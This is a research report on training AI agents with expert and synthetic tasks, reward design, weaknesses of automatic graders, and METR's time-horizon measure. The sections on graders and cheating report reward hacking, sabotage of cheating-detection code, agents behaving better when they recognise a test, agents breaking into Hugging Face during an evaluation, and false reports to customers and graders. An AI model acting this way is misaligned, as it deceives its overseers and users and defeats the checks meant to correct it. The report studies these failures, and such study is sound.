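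A fairly small set of expert-made tasks can clearly improve a model. EconoTimes reports that specialists at Mercor prepared 1,928 tasks and used them to train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large Chinese model. Its pass rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. At $200 to $2,000 each, the training tasks would have cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. The result comes from a company that sells such tasks and includes no comparison with cheaper ones, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tasks' quality. Mercor also told Huxiu that the leading labs have only 2% to 5% of the data they need, but this is hard to check because there is no agreed way to measure that need.

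The evidence points mainly to a shortage of quality, caused by too few people who can supervise the work. One founder told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard" but managing them and checking their output is. A researcher at a newer lab described the daily effort of keeping contractors motivated and making sure they do not simply use a language model. Finding experts has since become harder too. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president at Mercor, told Huxiu that a good Python programmer was no longer enough and the company now needed to see how a person connects different tools inside a customer-management system.

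A good supervisor has to know the job well enough to recognise a wrong answer and the models well enough to guess how they might cheat. Another founder said the company could earn more if it could make more tasks at the quality its customers required.

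## Training experiments with synthetic tasks and different rewards

Few people can supervise the writing of good training tasks, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. Several teams published such experiments in 2026, mostly with open models, whose weights anyone can download and train. Some teams also varied the reward, for example by giving failed attempts partial credit.

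### Environments for less than a dollar

In *GUI-GENESIS*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) built environments for agents that operate the small apps inside WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. An agent first tries a task in the real app while the system saves its screenshots and actions. A language model then uses this record to write a small web application with only the parts of the app that the task needs. It writes the grader into the same program. If the task is to order a burger without onions, the grader checks the cart's contents directly.

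The model then reviews its code and writes a script that performs the ideal sequence of actions. The environment passes if the script runs and earns the reward. Only 27% of the environments passed on the first try, but 83% passed within five. All 1,118 environments cost $302 to produce, or about 27 cents each. The check can miss errors because the same model wrote the app, the grader and the script, and could have misunderstood the task in the same way each time.

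The team used 969 of the environments to train Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that reads screenshots, with reinforcement learning. People then judged the model on 149 other tasks in the live apps. It completed 55 of them before this training and 63 after it. A copy trained in the live apps completed 61, so training in the imitation apps worked about as well. Training in the live apps also cost about $28,000 more per pass through the tasks, mainly to rent phones. With only 149 tasks, luck could explain much of the eight-task gain. The successful attempts were also short, averaging fewer than six steps.

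Other teams report similar costs. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) reports making 1,040 environments for $80. *EnvScaler* (2026) puts the cost at about $1 per environment and six cents per scenario within it. *AutoGym* (2026) gives $2 to $8 per task and estimates that an expert would charge $500 to $1,000.

Many synthetic tasks and environments are unusable. In *AutoEnv* (2025), 65 of 100 environments passed every check. The pass rate was 60% when a model chose the theme alone and 80% when a person revised it. *Rufus-Air* (2026) started with 10,000 synthetic tasks and kept about 2,000. Jiaxin Zhang's *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (2026) describes a project called Endless Terminals, which had a leading model attempt each task 16 times and discarded the tasks it never solved, about half of the total.

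Even if only one in five $8 tasks is usable, each usable task costs $40, still less than the $200 or more that builders usually charge. But faulty tasks that go undetected waste training compute. Discarding every task that a model fails 16 times also removes some good tasks that are too hard for that model.

### TerminalHorizon: making synthetic tasks longer

Synthetic tasks also tend to be short. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave one model samples from nine existing collections of command-line tasks. The model averaged 4 to 16 turns per task, depending on the collection, and 53 on tasks from their own system, TerminalHorizon.

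The first stage of TerminalHorizon creates a task and removes unintended help:

1. A planning model picks a kind of professional work that the existing tasks do not cover, and a research model reads documentation, code and problem reports about it.
2. A construction model writes the instruction, the environment, a reference solution and the grader.
3. Another model, which sees only the instruction and the environment, attempts the task.
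4. A reviewing model compares what that model did with the work the task was supposed to require. If the environment had already done some of the work, the construction model rebuilds it and the test starts again.

In one case, the agent had to calibrate data from a radio telescope. The first version of the environment included commands that did the numerical fitting, so the test model passed by running them. This task would have passed a check for solvability alone. The construction model removed the fitting commands but kept the tools for inspecting the data and measuring the remaining error. The next test model had to write its own fitting program. It found large errors, revised the program and passed.

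The second stage extends an accepted task with requirements that depend on earlier results. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a photo library from exported files. The first extension added a second round of synchronisation after both copies of the library had changed. A photo once rated 5 was now rated 4 in one copy and 3 in the other, and the agent had to apply a rule for such conflicts. The next extension added photos that had been archived in one copy and since edited in the other. The third also allowed the grouping of files to change.

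The team produced 1,535 environments this way. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model that served as the teacher, attempted each task twice. The team kept 2,852 of the trajectories and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to imitate them, without reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 46.8% | 60.7% |
| AutomationBench (business software) | 5.5% | 17.2% |
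| VitaBench (deliveries, local services and travel) | 20.5% | 31.8% |
| τ²-bench (airline customer service) | 79.0% | 84.5% |
| τ²-bench (retail customer service) | 84.9% | 87.5% |

The same data raised the Terminal-Bench scores of two other Qwen models by 13 and 15 percentage points, and training on all the trajectories worked better than training on 1,000. These comparisons show that the data helps, but not which part of the method caused the improvement, because the team did not train a model on tasks made without one of the stages.

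The closest outside comparison is Terminal-Universe, another synthetic collection. The same base model scored 52.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on 32,000 Terminal-Universe trajectories, and 55.8% after training on less than a tenth as many from TerminalHorizon. The gap is fewer than three of the benchmark's 89 tasks, so the two results are about level. TerminalHorizon's longer tasks may explain how it achieved a similar result with fewer trajectories, although the projects also differed in other ways.

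A reviewing model selected trajectories for training without access to their scores, based on whether the agent responded sensibly to what it found. The teacher passed only half of a sample of 100 tasks. If that rate holds for the whole set, at least 46% of the training trajectories ended in failure. Imitation can therefore make use of tasks that the teacher cannot finish. The team did not test whether training only on the successes would have produced a better model.

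Zou and colleagues also gave the trained model four research problems, with up to 12 hours for each. It scored between 8 and 27 points higher than the original model, on a scale of 0 to 100. The trained model used all the available time, while the original stopped within 80 minutes on three of the four problems. On one, which involved combining three-dimensional scans, the original stopped after 12 minutes because it had done well on a test it had designed itself, which ignored most of the scene. Each model attempted each problem only once, so these results are only case studies.

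### KLong: imitation, then longer time limits

In *KLong* (2026), Liu, Ma and colleagues trained an agent to reproduce machine-learning papers, a task that can take 12 hours and hundreds of turns. The record of such an attempt does not fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the model cannot even be trained to imitate the whole record in one piece.

The researchers collected papers from major conferences and had a model write marking criteria for each. Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced thousands of trajectories for the agent to imitate. The researchers cut each trajectory into overlapping pieces and began every piece with the instructions and the steps for reading the paper. This let the agent learn from late actions while still seeing the goal and the most recent steps.

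Reinforcement learning followed in stages, with time limits of two, four and six hours. A language model graded whatever code the agent had written when time ran out, so an unfinished attempt could still earn a reward.

The starting point was GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a model with 106 billion weights, after general fine-tuning. The team tested it on the 20 papers of PaperBench:

| Stage of training | Average score |
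|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 38.6 |
| Imitation of split trajectories | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, two-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Four-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Six-hour limit | 62.6 |

Imitation supplied nearly three-quarters of the gain and raised the average length of an attempt from 115 turns to 733. However, the model had not trained on the paper-reproduction trajectories before this stage, so the gain combines the effect of new data with the effect of splitting it. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with trajectories that were cut short instead of split.

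The evidence for longer time limits is also incomplete. Each stage added training as well as time, and the team did not compare the staged increases with a six-hour limit from the start. Between imitation and the final stage, scores rose on 14 papers and fell on six. One paper's score dropped from 42.6 to 1.3 at the two-hour stage and recovered to 35.8 at the next.

The PaperBench grader was also a language model. It read the code but did not run it, so a high score does not establish that the agent reproduced a paper's results.

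### When partial credit helps

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic comparison of rewards. It uses TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and then writes an itinerary. Automatic checks test whether the itinerary follows common-sense rules, such as not inventing a hotel, and meets the user's requirements, such as a budget.

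The team called its training method STAR and applied it to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. The models first imitated 1,198 successful trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2, with about nine tool calls each. They then trained with GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task, on 1,000 synthetic requests with eight attempts each. The team tried four rewards:

- **Success only** gives a point if the itinerary meets every requirement.
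- **Category credit** adds a point for meeting all the common-sense rules and another for meeting all the user's requirements.
- **Full partial credit** also counts the share of individual checks that the itinerary passes.
- **Staged credit** starts with full partial credit and moves to success only during training.

All four rewards score only the finished itinerary, not intermediate steps such as a useful search, so the study provides little evidence about grading individual steps. The table shows how many of the 1,000 test requests each model fully satisfied.

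| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Imitation only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Imitation, then success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Imitation, then category credit | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Imitation, then full partial credit | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Imitation, then staged credit | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Staged credit was the best reward for the two smaller models and the worst for the largest. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need more guidance and that a success-only reward is insufficient. Their scores only weakly support the second claim, because the success-only reward came within 3.3 points of the best reward at every model size, and chance alone can shift a score on 1,000 requests by a point or two. The clearest difference is at 7 billion weights, where staged credit scored 5.8 points lower than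 full partial credit.

The sparse reward probably worked so well because the models already succeeded some of the time after imitation training. If all requests were equally hard, a group of eight attempts at those pass rates would include at least one success 44% of the time for the smallest model and 83% for the largest. Similarly, *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* reports that in Endless Terminals, reinforcement learning barely improved a small model that had not first been trained by imitation.

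Task choice mattered more than reward choice. With staged credit and 1,000 requests, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests. It reached 45.3% after training on easy requests alone and only 25.9% after training on hard ones alone, where successes were too rare for effective training. This fits environment builders' advice to mix tasks with different pass rates.

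Adding more requests of the same kind helped little beyond 1,000. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 12.2% after imitation training, then 37.5% with 100 requests, 49.9% with 1,000 and 50.8% with 2,000.

Two training algorithms that are more complex than plain GRPO and explore a wider range of actions raised the smallest model's score from about 30% to 37%. With the largest model, both scored about four points lower than GRPO. The team also made tools fail at random during training. The 3-billion-parameter model tolerated failure rates of up to 5%, but at 10% it learned more slowly and scored clearly lower, even though the tools worked perfectly in the final test.

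### Transfer to unfamiliar work

An agent can improve on new tasks in a familiar environment without improving in other environments. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) treats these as separate tests. Good performance in unfamiliar environments is much closer to what a buyer of a general-purpose agent needs.

Wu and colleagues tested their travel agents on seven sets of factual questions, with a Wikipedia search engine as the only tool. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 18.1% before any training and 41.9% after imitating travel planning. Further training with full partial credit, its best reward for travel, lowered this to 36.7%, while training with category credit instead raised it slightly to 42.9%. At two of the three model sizes, the reward that worked best for travel worked worst for the questions. Increasing the training requests from 1,000 to 2,000 raised the 3-billion-parameter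 model's travel score by less than a point and lowered its question score by almost three.

Reinforcement learning on research papers improved KLong's performance on other work only slightly. The number of problems it solved rose from 304 after imitation to 314 of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, from 7 to 8 of 48 hard command-line tasks, and from 15 to 23 of 300 security tasks. These comparisons don't measure any transfer from the imitation stage, which produced most of the gain on papers.

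TerminalHorizon provides better evidence of transfer, because training on command-line tasks tripled the score on business software. The team found no overlap between its training tasks and the benchmarks, but the tasks covered 25 professional fields and included payroll and employee benefits, so the subject matter was not entirely new. In *Rufus-Air*, training on 2,000 synthetic tool-calling tasks raised scores by 7.8 points on a broad test of tool use and 9.8 points on retail customer service.

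Checking synthetic training environments seems to help more when the test resembles the training tasks. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compares small web agents trained in checked and unchecked environments. Those trained in checked environments scored 16.5 and 14.2 points higher on the two benchmarks most like the training tasks, but only 6.2 points higher on a third. These agents were also trained with a different reward, so checking may not account for the whole difference.

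Some general skills carry over from synthetic training to real tasks. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents in fictional worlds generated by fixed rules, without a language model or human author. The agents then got better at searching for real information. Memorising facts cannot explain this improvement, because the facts in training were invented. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) used under 30% of an existing collection of environments and reports better results than earlier training on that collection. It attributes much of what agents learn to the design of the graders.

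### What this implies for deployment

After STAR training, a model with 7 billion weights satisfied 62.8% of travel requests, while Kimi K2.5, a far larger general-purpose model, satisfied less than 15%. A company might get a similar benefit from a small model if it has one repetitive job, a stable set of tools and a reliable automatic check. It would still have to deal with the failures, which were more than a third of requests here. Real travel sites also change, unlike the fixed local database in these experiments.

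Conclusions about general-purpose agents are harder to draw. The trained models had 1.5 billion to 122 billion weights, and the leading models of December 2026 are much more capable. The reward that worked best for Wu and colleagues' smallest model worked worst for a model less than five times as large, so there is little reason to expect such findings to hold for the leading models. Models can also remain unreliable after large relative gains. TerminalHorizon's model tripled its score on business software but still failed five tasks in six.

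Imitation also depends on a capable teacher. KLong's final score of 62.6 remained below the 69.8 of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the model it had imitated. A developer that already has the strongest model has no better one to imitate. Reinforcement learning can take a student past its teacher when the grader is sound. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced usable successes on only about a quarter of the synthetic travel requests, but its 7-billion-parameter student later satisfied well over half of the similar requests in the test.

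Synthetic tasks therefore ease the shortage of training tasks for work that a program can check, such as command-line tasks, database updates and itineraries with fixed rules. Even there, adding more tasks helps only up to a point. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* reports that in one large project, average scores roughly doubled over the first few hundred environments and then levelled off.

Synthetic task generation helps much less with work whose quality is a matter of judgement, because the model that writes the task must also write the grading criteria, and its blind spots can end up in both. It is also hard to generate tasks that today's best models cannot solve, because an automatic filter cannot tell such tasks from broken ones.

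## Evidence that graders reward the wrong thing

A grader can accept bad work, reject good work, or reward something unrelated to quality. The harm depends largely on whether the errors follow a pattern. If a grader rejects one good attempt in ten at random, training still improves the model, but more slowly. The model learns to avoid a certain kind of solution, however, if the grader rejects every good attempt of that kind.

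### Five kinds of grader

| Grader | What it checks | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Whether code behaves correctly in chosen cases | Accepts code that is badly designed or fails in other cases |
| Check of the final state | Whether files or records end up as they should | Accepts a correct result that the agent reached improperly or described falsely |
| Comparison with a reference | Whether an answer matches a stored solution | Rejects a correct answer that looks different |
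| Language model with a rubric (a list of written criteria) | Whether the work meets the criteria | Gives credit for irrelevant features |
| Human expert | Whether the work is good in the expert's judgement | Disagrees with other experts |

A researcher at one of the newer labs told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass a coding task's unit tests, even though some are better designed. For example, an agent might fix a login bug in the code that every login page shares, or paste a check into the one page that the tests cover. Both fixes get the full reward, so training doesn't favor the one that protects the other pages.

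Graders that compare an answer with a stored reference tend to err by rejecting correct answers. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, an agent uses a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, a source of financial data, to find companies' annual growth rates over five years. If the stored answer is 7.4%, a strict comparison rejects 7.43%. Allowing a difference of half a percentage point solves this, but the grader then accepts 7.0%, which the agent might have got by using the wrong year.

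### Correct records and false explanations

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer-support desk that engineers at Uber built. The agent can look up customers, orders and company policies, then issue a refund, send a replacement or lock an account. The basic grader compares the final records with the correct ones but does not check what the agent told the customer.

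The team found that, with this reward alone, the agent misrepresented a constraint in about 40% of the attempts that earned a reward. It also made up facts in about 3.8% of attempts. For example, an agent might issue the right refund and leave the records correct, but tell the customer that the company accepts returns for 60 days when the limit is 30.

The paper does not explain how the team counted these cases or how many attempts it examined, so the 40% figure is weak evidence about other systems. The cause is easier to generalise, because a grader that does not check the agent's messages cannot penalise false ones, however carefully it checks the database.

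The engineers added a check that compares claims in the agent's reply with the results its tools returned. Another counts records before and after the attempt, to catch any that the agent created needlessly. The engineers also reward efficiency and penalise an agent for repeating a call that has already succeeded. As defined, this penalty would also apply to an agent that looks up an order again to confirm that a refund went through, so a new criterion can introduce one error while correcting another. The paper does not report how much the additions reduced false statements.

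### A speech experiment with a hidden second measure

To find out how far a reward has drifted from its purpose, researchers need a second measure that was not used in training. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) had one in *Can LLM Agents Automate Reinforcement Learning for Text-to-Speech?*, where they asked an agent to improve CosyVoice2, a small model that reads text aloud in a given speaker's voice. The agent chose training data, wrote the reward and ran reinforcement learning on the speech model.

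Part of the reward came from UTMOS22, a program that predicts how natural a recording would sound to listeners. The agent reshaped this score so that the reward rose most steeply around a rating of 3, and applied it only to Mandarin. The researchers then scored the same recordings with UTMOSv2, a different program they had hidden from the agent.

| Test recordings | Naturalness in the reward? | Gain on the training measure | Gain on the hidden measure | Ratio |
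|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | Yes | 0.261 | 0.183 | 1.43 |
| Difficult Mandarin | Yes | 0.319 | 0.204 | 1.56 |
| English | No | 0.121 | 0.136 | 0.89 |

In Mandarin, the training measure overstated the gain by 43% and 56%. In English, where training had not used the measure, the two programs roughly agreed. This is an early stage of Goodhart's law, when the score and the real quality are both still rising but the score is rising faster.

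The speech did improve on the hidden measures, with the share of recordings that had a clear fault falling from 13.4% to 6.1%. However, one test for a fault is a naturalness rating below 3, which is where the agent had made its reward steepest, so the drop may overstate the improvement.

The two programs might score Mandarin differently for reasons unrelated to training, which would weaken the comparison between languages. Another result from the same study is evidence against this. The agent had separately improved the part of the speech model that plans the sounds, without using naturalness as a reward. For that version, the hidden measure showed gains in Mandarin and the training measure showed none, so the training measure does not always overstate progress in Mandarin. However, the gains were tiny, and the study covers only one speech model and one agent's work.

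The researchers made a similar mistake themselves. When they combined two improved parts of the speech model, they had to choose how strongly to apply one of them. They chose full strength, where the training measure was highest, but a hidden measure of similarity to the speaker's voice peaked at half strength.

The researchers' safeguards also missed a leak. Instructions given to the agent had included the test set word for word, but a check against using the test set ran 26 times and found nothing because it covered only the models the agent submitted, not the text it read. The researchers discovered the leak from a complete log of the agent's work and identified nine affected records. They concluded that measurement limited the agent more than reasoning did.

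### Whether cheating spreads

The flaw in the speech agent's reward was unintentional, but other researchers plant faults deliberately to see whether a model exploits them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. An agent that followed the instructions would fail, so an agent could pass only by satisfying the tests instead. In one version of the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks. Programmers can create the same conflict by accident when they change what a program should do and forget to update its tests.

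Rewarding a model for cheating on faulty tasks can also make it misbehave elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), who work mainly at Anthropic, gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks that were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in ways that no task had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

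After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The researchers had more success when they changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. That misbehaviour therefore seems to depend partly on whether training presents cheating as a violation.

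The experiment shows that the habit can spread. It does not show how often this would happen in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the information about cheating and selected vulnerable tasks. But the tasks came from real training, so a faulty grader can do more damage than just wasting compute.

### Cheating rates at the end of 2026

Environment builders said in early 2026 that models cheated less than they had a year earlier. Tests from late 2026 support this for some developers' models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the first results of a tracker from Gray Swan, an AI safety company. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

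The tracker uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, so 0.8% may represent only one or two runs. Its definition of cheating is also broad. It includes a case in which an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using. Some people would call that carelessness, and a test with a narrower definition could produce quite different rates.

Anthropic's models had higher cheating rates on another benchmark, which is still in development. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the environments, and two environments accounted for much of its cheating.

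peralice then took one environment in which Fable 5.2 did cheat and added a line at the start of the instructions, which told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The added line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate by about four-fifths but made little difference to its predecessor's. A low cheating rate on a benchmark may therefore partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. Even without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor, which could mean that Anthropic's training had improved its conduct or that it sometimes recognised the test unaided. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

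Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 point to the same difficulty. The company used tools that examine the model's internal activity, and judged that in 43% of the audit transcripts the model was treating the situation as a test and this had shaped a choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a customer cannot work out how an agent's behavior in tests should carry over to its behavior at work.

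A model can also earn high grades in ways that a cheating test wouldn't count. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one commentator's impression, based partly on other users' reactions. It is compatible with Astra's very low rate on Gray Swan's tracker, because an agent can earn a higher grade by expanding a task without tampering with anything or crossing a boundary.

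Work published in 2026 found that major agent benchmarks can be exploited, so some high scores may overstate what agents can do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### Judging research proposals

Tests for cheating depend on someone knowing what honest success looks like. But no program can check whether a research proposal is good, and carrying out the project may take months. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research.

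The team had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them assessed the proposals for each question, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements with a partner. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, who was strongly confident, scored at least two points apart. The model has to pick the one the researcher preferred.

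Random guessing would score 50%. The models scored between about 41% and 60%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. The team estimates that other experienced researchers would score 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If all 19 models tested had guessed independently, the highest score would be expected to be about 60%. The best evidence that Fable 5 has some skill is that its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. When it had to score each proposal separately, longer reasoning raised its score from 46% to 58%.

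Fable 5 did much worse when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions, but its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about four of the other 18, which is much worse than guessing. According to Baig and colleagues, the models concentrated on how well a proposal answered the question, although they had been given a rubric with instructions not to. The models' explanations suggest that the question drove the choice for 42% of the same-question pairs, compared with 5% of the others.

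Swapping the order of the proposals also changed the probability that a grading model gave to its choice by up to 25 percentage points, even though a proposal's position has nothing to do with its quality.

### How much expert opinion can settle

The human figure of 77% applies to pairs that the team selected because an expert saw a clear difference. Across judgements at every level of confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions. They had about six minutes to assess each of 15 proposals, and they sometimes disagreed because someone had misread the text. More time might have raised their agreement with one another, and perhaps the models' agreement with them.

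Expert preference also isn't the same as research value, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could in principle be better at predicting which project would succeed. TASTE cannot show whether this is so, because nobody carried out the proposals. It does show that the models tested were poor substitutes for these experts' opinions, and a developer who used a model to grade such work would be using it as that kind of substitute.

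*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals, written by six models from literature available in 2025, with human papers published in 2026. Experts then reviewed a selection without knowing which was which. The models' proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and were furthest behind in their expected chance of success. A grader that rewards clear, confident writing would therefore reward the quality that least distinguishes weak proposals from strong ones.

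Agents do better at research when they can see results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI development and measured how much computing each model needed for its experiments. The leading models' computing efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Separately, Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce faults such as deception in small models. The agents' best method worked better than experienced researchers' ideas, and it also worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

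In both studies the agents could try something, measure the outcome and try again, whereas an agent writing a proposal gets no such feedback. This suggests that the lack of a measurable result, rather than the subject matter, explains much of the models' poor performance on TASTE. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this is only a likely explanation.

### What an unreliable judge costs in training

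Suppose a developer trains a model on pairs of proposals, using a judge that picks the better one 60% of the time. If the judge's mistakes are random, they partly cancel out. The judge picks the better proposal 20 percentage points more often than the worse one, compared with 100 points for a perfect judge. The useful signal is a fifth as strong, so the developer needs roughly 25 times as many comparisons as with a perfect judge to teach the model the same thing. With a judge that was right 77% of the time, the developer would need between three and four times as many.

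More data does not help when the mistakes follow a pattern. If a judge always prefers the proposal that repeats the wording of the question, a model trained on a million of its comparisons will learn to repeat the wording. Fable 5's results on pairs that shared a question look more like patterned mistakes than random ones. A developer could not tell the two apart from overall accuracy alone.

Using several judges has the same limitation. If 13 judges were each right 60% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 77% of the time, about as often as the human researchers. Thirteen runs of one model would share that model's preferences, so their majority vote would be much less accurate. Models from different developers may also share some preferences, as the widespread attention to the question in TASTE suggests. Arora and colleagues combine several model judges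 in their support desk but do not report how much this improved the scores.

### Rubrics, second measures and expert audits

A clear rubric can help a model judge considerably. Baig and colleagues gave five models the rubric that the human researchers had used, and also tried adding examples of the researchers' judgements:

| Model | No rubric | Rubric | Rubric and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 59% |
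| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 66% |

The rubric raised every model's score, by 7 points on average, though most individual gains were within the margin of error. The examples helped two models and hurt the other three. Models that saw examples often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Leaving out the research question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared one.

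A hidden second measure is most useful for detecting that a reward has gone wrong. In the speech study, it showed that about a third of the apparent gain in Mandarin was not real. The second measure has to stay out of training, because if a developer adds it to the reward, the model will start to exploit it too, and the developer will need another hidden measure.

TASTE also tried to improve the experts' grades through discussion and by selecting confident judgements. Discussion alone did not raise agreement across all judgements, which was 53% before and 49% after. Agreement rose only among strongly confident judgements, from 59% to 68%, and these made up less than a fifth of the total. Requiring a two-point gap between the scores raised agreement to about 80%. By the study's timetable, the experts spent around 90 hours in total, or about an hour for each of the 92 pairs in the benchmark.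 At that rate, experts could not grade every attempt in training.

Experts can instead audit a random sample of the attempts that an automatic grader accepted, although a small sample will probably miss rare cheating. If 10% of the accepted attempts are cheats, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are cheats, the experts have to check about 300 attempts for a similar chance.

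An audit also depends on the expert recognising the cheat. When peralice skimmed the attempts that the benchmark's graders had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's descriptions of its work were so convincing that the graders seemed wrong. On closer inspection, the numbers in the model's code differed from those it had reported by enough to change what the solution did.

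## Measuring how long a task agents can complete

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what agents can do. To calculate it, METR needs a sound grader for each task and a reliable estimate of how long the task takes a human. Both are harder to get for the long tasks needed to test the newest agents.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to complete it as quickly as they can. They get the same instructions as the agent and have about five years of relevant experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, the length is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, which is 60 minutes. One very slow time raises a geometric mean less than it raises an ordinary average.

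Next, the agent attempts each task several times, and a grader passes or fails each attempt. Suppose there are five tasks at each of five lengths, and an imaginary agent attempts every task six times:

| Human time | Attempts passed | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 24 of 30 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 20 of 30 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 15 of 30 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
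| 4 hours | 10 of 30 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 8 hours | 6 of 30 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, so the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from four hours to eight. Barry set out the formula in a March 2026 research note for METR. It amounts to:

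success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, T₅₀ is the agent's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of T₅₀ and β that best fit the results. For the imaginary agent, T₅₀ is two hours and β is 1, so each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. The 80% horizon is T₅₀ × (1/4)^(1/β), or 30 minutes. Real results scatter widely around the curve, unlike these invented ones, which lie exactly on it.

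Some of METR's tasks are variations on one another, so METR groups them into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To estimate the uncertainty in the horizon, METR repeats the calculation many times on random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts. The resulting confidence interval shows how much the horizon might have differed with another set of similar tasks.

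A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task has to be a single piece of work. METR would not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one.

### From minutes to a working week

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the grader had errors or agents could easily cheat.

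| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
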